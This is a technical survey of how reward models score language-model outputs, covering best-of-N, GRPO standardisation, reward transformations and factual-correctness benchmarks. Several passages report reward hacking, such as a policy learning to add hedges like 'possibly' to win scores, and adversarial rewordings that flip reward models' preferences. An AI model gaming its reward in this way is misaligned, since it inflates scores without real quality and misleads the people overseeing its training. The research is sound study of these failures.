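*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the result of best-of-N sampling from the ranking alone. Sort the possible responses from the lowest score to the highest, and let $F_i$ be the probability that the language model writes response $i$ or one ranked below it. Best-of-N returns response $i$ if none of the N samples ranks higher and at least one of them is $i$. The probability of this is

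$$F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N$$

Suppose a model writes a bad response 50% of the time, a fair one 30% and a good one 20%. If the user sees only the highest-scoring of four samples, that response is good 59% of the time, fair 35% and bad 6%. These percentages are the same whether bad, fair and good responses score 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that the results of best-of-N depend only on the average true quality of the responses at each rank, so rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot improve the results. The ranks near the top matter more as N grows. With 100 samples, adding another mostly changes choices among the top 1% of responses, so mistakes there do the most damage.

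### Training on the average score

Suppose a user describes a symptom. A cautious answer scores 1, a correct specific diagnosis scores 3, and a wrong one scores −0.5. If the policy can't predict whether its diagnosis will be right, and both outcomes are equally likely, diagnosing averages 1.25, so training favours it over caution.

The log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(r)$, rises whenever the score rises, so applying it to every score keeps the three responses in the same order. But the cautious answer now gets −0.31, which is higher than the average of −0.51 for diagnosing. The table adds two other transformations that preserve the order.

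| What the policy maximises | Cautious answer | Right or wrong diagnosis | Average for diagnosing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 or −0.5 | 1.25 | Diagnosing |
| $e$ raised to the score | 2.7 | 20.1 or 0.6 | 10.3 | Diagnosing |
| Sigmoid of the score | 0.73 | 0.95 or 0.38 | 0.67 | Caution |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | −0.31 | −0.05 or −0.97 | −0.51 | Caution |

Best-of-N would pick the same answer in all four rows if it were given the same set of written answers. As in the earlier gamble example, knowing only the order of the outcomes isn't enough to tell whether the risk is worth taking.

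Differences also matter when the policy has full control over what it writes, because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises the average score minus this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by about 9 if their scores differ by 2.2, and by about 81 if they differ by 4.4. Without the penalty, an ideal policy that could choose any response would always write the top-scoring one, so the order would again be enough.

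### What a transformation does to the gaps

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked which order-preserving transformation developers should use. They recommend

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that is good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid here is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. The policy therefore maximises the logarithm of that probability instead of its log-odds.

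This greatly reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

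The reference score matters because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. In the diagnosis example, the reference score was 0. If it is 4 instead, the transformed value is −3.05 for caution and −2.91 for diagnosing, so training favours diagnosing again. When scores are far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the policy takes nearly the same risks as it would with raw scores.

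The researchers trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates than those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. They also less often produced two patterns that raised raw scores, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both judges used for the win rates were AI models, and one had been trained on the same preference dataset. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the results worse.

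The transformation doesn't recover preference strength. In the earlier example, the gap was 4.6 for the spelling correction and 0.4 for the hidden dosing correction, a ratio of about 11. If the worse answer in each pair scores the same as the reference, the transformation reduces the ratio to about 4. If the better answer in each pair matches the reference instead, the ratio rises to about 18. These changes come from the choice of reference, regardless of how much the dose matters.

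Transforming a single reward model's scores never changes which response best-of-N picks, but transforming several models' scores before adding them can. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while response B has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw log-odds both add up to 4.4, so they tie. With the transformation, A scores higher because its chance of beating the reference on both is 81%, compared with 45% for B, assuming the two judgements are independent.

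### Standardising scores within a group

Many developers now train policies with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The division also removes the overall size of the gaps between scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get advantages of −1, 0 and 1, although the gaps in the first are ten times as large.

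*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in a group of $G$ responses add up to $G-1$, unless all the scores are equal. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, whether the lead is 0.01 or 10.

Standardising therefore keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group but discards differences between groups. Suppose half the responses to one prompt contain a spelling mistake and half the responses to another contain a hidden dosing mistake. With raw scores, correcting the spelling would earn eleven times as much reward as correcting the dose. After standardising, both corrections get the same advantage. This reduces the reward model's error here, but standardising would also erase the difference if the model had correctly learned that the dose matters more.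 If both mistakes occur in answers to the same prompt, correcting the spelling still counts eleven times as much.

The division can also magnify noise. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and standardising enlarges it to the same size as a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training with and without the division, using a Bradley-Terry style reward. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests judged by GPT-4o, from 57.0% to 61.2%. On mathematics problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, removing it made little difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster improvement without the division, but its method multiplied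 the remaining differences by six, so larger updates may explain part of the gain.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular algorithms and finds that their objectives differ in how they treat the group's standard deviation, not in how they subtract the mean.

### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. They measured the separation by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the responses the policy tends to write. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that limit tenfold.

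In their main experiment, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true scores. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, and these models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They made a sixth model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100%. All the models' scores were on the same overall scale, but the variance of the scores was 0.11 for the compressed model and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the others.

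The policy trained on the perfectly accurate but compressed scores improved more slowly than the policies trained on less accurate scores. In the first few passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores. That advantage may not last, because with longer training the true score of a policy trained on a less accurate model levels off sooner and can fall. Razin and colleagues prove that, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

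The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy.

### Different scores for equally good responses

More variance helps only if it reflects real differences in quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. They use two measures, both with a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a score gap counts as a tie:

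$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. In one example, the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but if the scores are read as log-odds, the gap of 18 implies that annotators would prefer Djokovic by about 66 million to one. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

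A reward model can be oversensitive and still rank every better response above every worse one. Suppose good responses score between 0.5 and 1.5 and bad ones between −0.5 and 0.5. Best-of-N then always picks a good response if the samples include one, and it doesn't matter which. But in training, two good responses can differ by almost a full point, about as much as the average gap between good and bad. Training then rewards the policy for whatever raises the score within the good group, even if that is only style.

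#### Evidence that it causes reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy gets high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. To test whether oversensitivity causes reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built a preference dataset with a known flaw. In 80% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions correctly and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs, then trained a policy on its scores.

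The policy first became better at following instructions, then worse as it hedged more. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it eventually replied "You could be a Casino possibly" and added more hedges. The decline was milder with 10% of such pairs instead of 20%. The experiment shows that a small preference unrelated to correctness can spoil training, but not how often this happens with ordinary data, because the researchers added the preference themselves.

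#### Grouping scores into levels

Their remedy replaces the scores with a few whole-number levels, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units, and measure how much the scores vary.
2. For each pair of responses to a prompt, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen threshold.
3. Group the responses so that this probability is high for every pair within a group.
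4. Number the groups from the lowest average score to the highest, and use these numbers as the rewards.

If all the responses fall into one group, their rewards are equal and the prompt has no direct effect on training, so GRPO can't magnify the small differences between them. In the hedging experiment, the policy trained on levels settled on a plain answer to the riddle and kept its accuracy. The researchers also tested four public reward models on questions with several correct answers, treating all the correct answers as equally good:

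| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw scores | With levels | Specificity, raw scores | With levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

They then trained policies with each reward model and tested them on mathematics and instruction following. Levels beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never worse by that much, though one standard deviation is a loose standard with only three runs per setting. Some of the gains only meant that the policy got less worse during training. On the MATH benchmark, one policy scored 47.2% before training, 39.5% after training with GRM's raw scores, and 45.9% after training with levels.

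Grouping discards most of the information about strength, because neighbouring levels are always one point apart. It also assumes that a small score gap means a small difference in quality. With a threshold between 0.4 and 4.6, the safe answer and the one with the hidden dosing mistake would probably be put in the same level, while the answer with the spelling mistake would still lose a point. Methods that learn strength from graded labels use new information from annotators, whereas grouping uses only the scores.

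### Which scoring errors harm training?

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as one error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that such errors can slow training down, make no difference or even speed it up. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes a response up at a rate of

$$\text{probability of the response} \times (\text{its score} - \text{the policy's average score})$$

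Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, with true scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. The push is 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The second push is about 26 times as large only because the policy writes the mediocre response more often. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its push becomes slightly negative, and the policy moves towards the excellent one.

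| Scoring error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad but common response gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless |
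| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Can be helpful |

"Harmful" here means harmful to training. An error that helps training can still hurt best-of-N. If the samples contain only mediocre and bad responses, a reward model that scores them all −1 can't separate the mediocre from the bad.

The theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, but an experiment with language models supports it. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both let it learn both.

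#### What this means for pairwise accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training will probably make those responses less likely anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure best predicted the improvement. The adjusted accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

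A benchmark score is therefore a weak guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that low scores on its benchmark roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were trained from a different base model than the policy.

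The pattern of label errors can matter more than their number. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the training update from correct labels on mathematics problems with updates from altered labels. It measured their agreement in direction using a cosine corrected for sampling noise, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1, because errors on different prompts cancelled out. The cosine fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. When the rule flipped about 31% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

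A learned reward model scored 0.98 in the same test, so its errors shifted the update only slightly. Wilson and colleagues made this comparison at the start of training, on one small language model. Over many steps, slight shifts can add up if they stay in the same direction.

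## How often do reward models prefer the factually correct answer?

Annotators can miss mistakes, so a reward model that agrees with them may still prefer a false answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers use responses that they know to be right or wrong for reasons other than an annotator's preference. They build a correctness test in four steps:

1. They collect questions and have language models write several responses to each.
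2. They sort the responses into correct and incorrect, using an answer key, a computer program or independent checkers.
3. They give the reward model the question and one response at a time, without the label, and record the scores.
4. They count how often the correct response scores highest.

A reward model that gave random scores would be right 50% of the time on pairs and 25% of the time when one correct response competes with three wrong ones. The same accuracy therefore means more in the second format. With four responses, 85% accuracy covers 80% of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

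$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.80$$

A model that picks the one correct response out of four for 85% of prompts has covered 80% of the distance from chance (25%) to a perfect score. With two responses, where chance is 50%, a model needs 90% accuracy to cover the same share. When a model fails with four responses, the correct one may still have outscored two of the three wrong ones. At 85% accuracy, the correct response therefore outscores between 85% and 95% of the individual wrong responses.

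### RewardBench 2's factuality set

*RewardBench 2* includes 475 factuality prompts that people typed into a chatbot. In one, the user asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. The wrong answers often contain mistakes deep inside a response that otherwise looks fine. One of the wrong cricket answers describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

Some of the wrong answers were mistakes by language models answering normally, and others came from models that the researchers had instructed to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. They then asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to pick the most accurate of the four and discarded the group if it disagreed with GPT-4o, which removed about 30% of the groups. They also checked some of the remaining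 examples by hand.

Reward models did worst when the researchers built the set with only natural errors, rather than only deliberate ones or both. The final set is a mixture in which about 44% of the cases are natural, because natural errors alone would have given too few prompts. A model instructed to make mistakes may write things that fit the topic badly, which would make those mistakes easier to detect. A natural error is text that a language model produced as a likely answer, and a reward model built from a similar language model may contain the same misconception. Accuracy on the mixed set therefore probably overstates how well reward models catch the mistakes a policy makes in ordinary use.

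Discarding the disputed groups makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the hardest questions. If a reward model were right on 80% of the groups that the researchers kept and 50% of those they discarded, its overall accuracy would be 71%. The two checkers can also share a false belief, in which case a reward model that prefers the correct answer is marked wrong.

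The factuality score is still useful in practice. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. Of the six categories in *RewardBench 2*, factuality best predicted how good the chosen responses were on average.

### What other correctness tests control for

#### Errors that models make on their own

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, used ordinary responses rather than ones with deliberate errors, because altered responses don't resemble those that a reward model scores during training. They took 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers and collected 32 responses to each, 81,760 in total, from four language models. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test academic and scientific knowledge. The other three cover mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, so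 whether a response is "correct" often has little to do with facts about the world.

Frick and colleagues also tested a simple length baseline. On difficult prompts, it predicted 60% of people's choices between chatbot answers, while the reward model ArmoRM predicted 61%. On the correctness set, ArmoRM again scored 61%, but the length baseline scored 46%, which is below chance. A preference for long answers can therefore help a reward model match people's choices without helping it identify correct answers.

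#### Differences between writers

JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The same language model wrote both responses in each pair, and only one is objectively correct (*FastGuide*, 2026). A reward model therefore can't succeed by recognising which response came from the stronger language model. *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from, and taking both responses from the same model removes that bias.

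Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page lists 350 items and shows each pair in both orders. Order can affect judges that are given both responses together, but not a reward model that scores each response separately.

#### Style

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model gives more weight to substance than to style. Its wrong responses contain a small but decisive error, unsafe guidance or an unnecessary refusal. The researchers also vary the length and style of the responses, so a plain correct answer may be paired with a longer wrong one.

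Only 129 of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts concern facts, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). These are general chat questions where the researchers inserted factual errors into answers by GPT-4o. Another 757 prompts test mathematics or code, and 441 test whether the model should refuse a request. A reward model could therefore improve its overall score a great deal without getting better at detecting false statements. The inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were in *RewardBench 2*.

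### Scores in 2026

*Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, has the most recent broad comparison. The best scalar (single-number) reward model in it, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 75.1% on the correctness part of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. The comparison omits some stronger models, including a version of the same reward model built on Llama, so these scores aren't records.

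Models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have done better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained one that reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench. Wizwand's *reward model evaluation* page, which aggregates benchmark results, lists 88.2% on *RewardBench 2*'s factuality set for an unnamed scalar model, 96% on RM-Bench for a Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and 93.3% on JudgeBench for a system called OpenRS. These second-hand figures are weaker evidence than results from the original papers, but they suggest the best systems are well ahead of those in the September comparison.

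| Test | Chance | Best scalar model in *Diffusion Reward Models* | Reasoning model by Wang and colleagues | Highest result listed by Wizwand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | – | – | 88.2% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 50% | 75.1% | – | – |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 96% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 73.4% | 82.0% | 93.3% |

With 350 pairs, a JudgeBench score of 73% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so small differences may be due to chance. The gap of almost nine points between the scalar model and the reasoning model is less likely to be due to chance, but the models were also trained on different data, so reasoning may not explain all of it.

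Models from 2024 scored much lower. The best scalar model Frick and colleagues tested, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% on their correctness set. It scored 77% on MMLU-Pro but only 59% on GPQA, whose science questions are harder. In the September comparison, GPT-4o scored 59.8% on JudgeBench and ArmoRM 53.2%, barely above chance.

On *RewardBench 2*'s factuality set, several models from 2025 were already close to Wizwand's figure. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6%, and LMUnit, a language model that acts as a judge, scored 87.2%. General-purpose chatbots weren't necessarily better than these specialised models, though they were probably much larger than the Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%.

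#### Can a reward model flag its own mistakes?

If a reward model's wrong choices were always uncertain, developers could avoid them by ignoring uncertain choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* tested this with a model that produces many possible scores for each response. The model picked one response as the best for each prompt in the correctness set, and the researchers then dropped the 30% of prompts where its choice was least certain.

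Dropping the reward model's least certain choices raised the share of correct choices from 44.7% to 48.3% on GPQA and from 60.9% to 62.9% on MMLU-Pro. If every dropped choice had been wrong, these shares would have reached about 64% and 87%, so the model was fairly sure of many of its wrong choices on knowledge questions. Its uncertainty was a better indicator of errors in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0%.

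### Knowing the fact or recognising the signs

A reward model can score the correct answer higher without having learned the relevant fact, because correct answers are often also better written or more clearly explained. For the same reason, it can score a false answer higher when that answer is confident or polished.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives an example in which style is unlikely to explain the preference for the correct answer. When the prompt is a question about the capital of Italy, "Rome" gets the highest score of five responses. If the response continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score falls but partly recovers. With the false ending "also known as The City of Love", the score falls. The two endings have the same form, so the reward model must be using some association between Rome and its nickname. That association could simply reflect how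 often the words appear together in the training data, and the example covers only one question and one model.

Training data has a large effect even when the starting model stays the same. *RewardBench 2* reports results for reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of comparisons. Factuality accuracy was 75.4% with the Tulu data and 62.5% with the Skywork data, although the Skywork version was better at recognising responses that answered the question asked. Both reward models presumably started with the same factual knowledge, so the difference must come largely from how they learned to use it. However, part of the Tulu advantage may be artificial. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu comparisons and also helped label the factuality test, so a model trained on its judgements may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

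Larger models also did better. With both datasets combined, accuracy was 74.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 81.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is what we'd expect if factual knowledge helps, since larger language models generally have more of it, but they are also better at recognising subtle features of the text.

#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a model explains its verdict, researchers can examine its reasons as well. Wang and colleagues compared the reasons given by 19 language models with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, and another language model checked how many of these appeared among the five main reasons given by the model being tested. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the points.

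OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly rejected the response that broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3 identified both faults, but o3-mini instead praised the response it chose for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

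The researchers then trained a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts, and rewarding those more when the judge's reasons better matched the experts'. It scored 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than a version trained on verdicts alone. The experts' reasons came from general preference data, so the improvement in correctness suggests that the benefit of better reasons carried over to new kinds of question. However, the reasons a model writes may be plausible but have had little influence on its verdict.

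### What happens when researchers remove the question?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models need the question to score a solution. They used models trained to estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The training data were solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not human preferences.

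The researchers removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers at random, and left the solution unchanged. They measured how far each score moved in either direction. Removing the question changed the scores least, replacing it changed them more, and changing the numbers generally had the largest effect, especially on simple word problems.

They also used the scores for best-of-N sampling. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks by a small general language model (Llama 3.2 1B) and a stronger mathematics model (Qwen2.5-Math 7B), each with a different reward model.

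| What the reward model received | Llama, best of 8 | Qwen, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| Full solution only | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% | 65.4% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 64.6% |

When the question was removed, selecting solutions by reward model score kept about 71% of its benefit for Llama and 81% for Qwen. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect whether a solution is coherent, and depend less on understanding the problem than the models' accuracy suggests.

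The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. A mathematics solution often repeats the numbers from the question, and a reader can find an arithmetic mistake in it without seeing the question. A high score for a solution shown without its question may therefore reflect a real check of the steps.

The other two changes show that the reward models do use the question when they have it. With Llama, substituting a different question did more harm than removing the question, and wiped out the whole benefit of selection. Every solution is wrong for the new question, so a model that compares the solution with the question has no good reason to prefer the one that was originally correct. Changing the numbers usually makes a correct solution wrong too, so a good reward model should change its score. Xu and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a reliance on consistency,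 but checking that a solution uses the right numbers is part of checking that it is correct.

These results apply only partly to facts. A reward model can judge the sentence "Rome is the capital of Italy" without seeing the question, but it needs the question to judge the answer "Rome" or to reject a true statement that answers something else. Researchers could separate knowledge from coherence by testing pairs of equally coherent answers that differ in a single fact, as RM-Bench's chat questions come close to doing.

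### Do correct preferences survive small changes?

A reward model that relies on a fact should keep preferring the correct answer when someone rewords it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes attempts to break this preference using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Each pair of answers contained the dataset's best answer and a language model's answer that differed enough from the reference to count as wrong.

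In the first method, the researchers found the words that most influenced each score and asked GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the reward model preferred the wrong answer. In the second, they added a phrase to each answer. One question was when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model preferred the correct answer, August 2, 1776, to the popular one, July 4. It switched to July 4 after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the wrong one that it was helpful and safe.

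The researchers started with pairs that the reward model ranked correctly and kept the changes that reversed its choice, so accuracy on the altered pairs necessarily fell from 100% to 0%. The result shows that such reversals exist, even in the leading Skywork-Reward-V2 models, but not how common they are. The first method is also a much harsher test than ordinary rewording because it searches for influential words.

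The added phrases are a less convincing test of factual knowledge, because a reader who doesn't know the date could reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning that it may be misleading. If the model had learned the date, the warning should not have changed its ranking, so the reversal still suggests that the model's preference for the correct date was weak compared with the effect of the phrase.

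The researchers also trained a small correction that adjusts the reward model's scores using features of its hidden states. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the correction restored the correct preference in 92% of the TruthfulQA pairs with added phrases but only 52% of the reworded ones. Accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed at 99% or higher. Rewording is harder to correct because it can change the scores in many ways, whereas added phrases leave a recognisable pattern that a correction can learn.

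To measure how often ordinary rewording changes a reward model's preferences, researchers would have to reword every pair, including those the model originally got wrong. Accuracy alone could hide much of the instability. If a model ranked 85 of 100 pairs correctly and rewording reversed its preference on five of those and three of the others, eight preferences would have changed, but accuracy would fall only to 83%.

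Formatting outside the answer's text can affect a reward model's scores. Chat models expect special markers at the start and end of each message. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that leaving out the end marker reduced the "random-prompt mismatch margin" of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 3.16 to 0.51, while leaving out the start marker made no difference. Judging by its name, this margin measures how much higher a response scores with its own prompt than with a random one. If so, a small formatting mistake can make this reward model much less sensitive to whether a response answers the question.

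## Why do confident or polished errors score well?

Annotators can tell at a glance whether an answer sounds confident or is neatly laid out, but checking its facts takes effort. If they judge partly by confidence and layout, these features become more common among the chosen responses. A reward model can then rely on them more heavily than the annotators did.

### What annotators notice

In an early test, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, and a different group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Factual errors are also harder to spot than refusals, and crowdworkers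 agreed less about them, with scores of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

As a check, the researchers sometimes paired a text with a prompt it didn't answer. This made the text irrelevant without making its statements any less true. Crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these texts, so they probably formed an overall impression first and let it affect their judgments of particular faults.

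To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The experiment covered 1,500 texts and 7,200 annotations. Because an instruction could change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left out refusals, whose rate had risen from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

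Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without an instruction, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't an independent standard. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated (0.68), but this may be partly because good answers seem more assertive.

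*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed each of 800 participants a picture of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They left some explanations intact and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in others, then varied only the words that express certainty, such as "perhaps" or "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

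These rates are well below the 58% average for explanations with a planted error, so they seem to include the flawless explanations too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not the explanation contained one. After adjusting for the type of error, the researchers estimated that confident wording lowered the log-odds of reporting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording, which would reduce a rate of 50% to 38%.

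In one study, participants who missed an error planted in an explanation agreed with its verdict almost as much as those who read a flawless explanation, averaging 4.08 compared with 4.21 on a seven-point scale. Those who noticed the error averaged 3.30. An unnoticed error therefore lowers a response's rating very little. However, participants judged moral reasoning, where there is no fact to look up, and each saw only one explanation instead of comparing two.

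### What the comparisons then contain

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in the public comparison datasets behind an open reward model. Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Annotators therefore slightly preferred plain statements to those expressing certainty or doubt, and hedged text did worst.

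This still encourages overconfidence, because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up. They relied on about 90% of plain answers, the same as for answers marked as certain, but only about 10% of hedged answers. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty for hedging by stating a guess as a fact.

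Structured formatting is more strongly associated with winning a comparison than technical jargon is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one response used a structured format such as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. These counts don't control for correctness, so the structured responses may also have been better in other ways.

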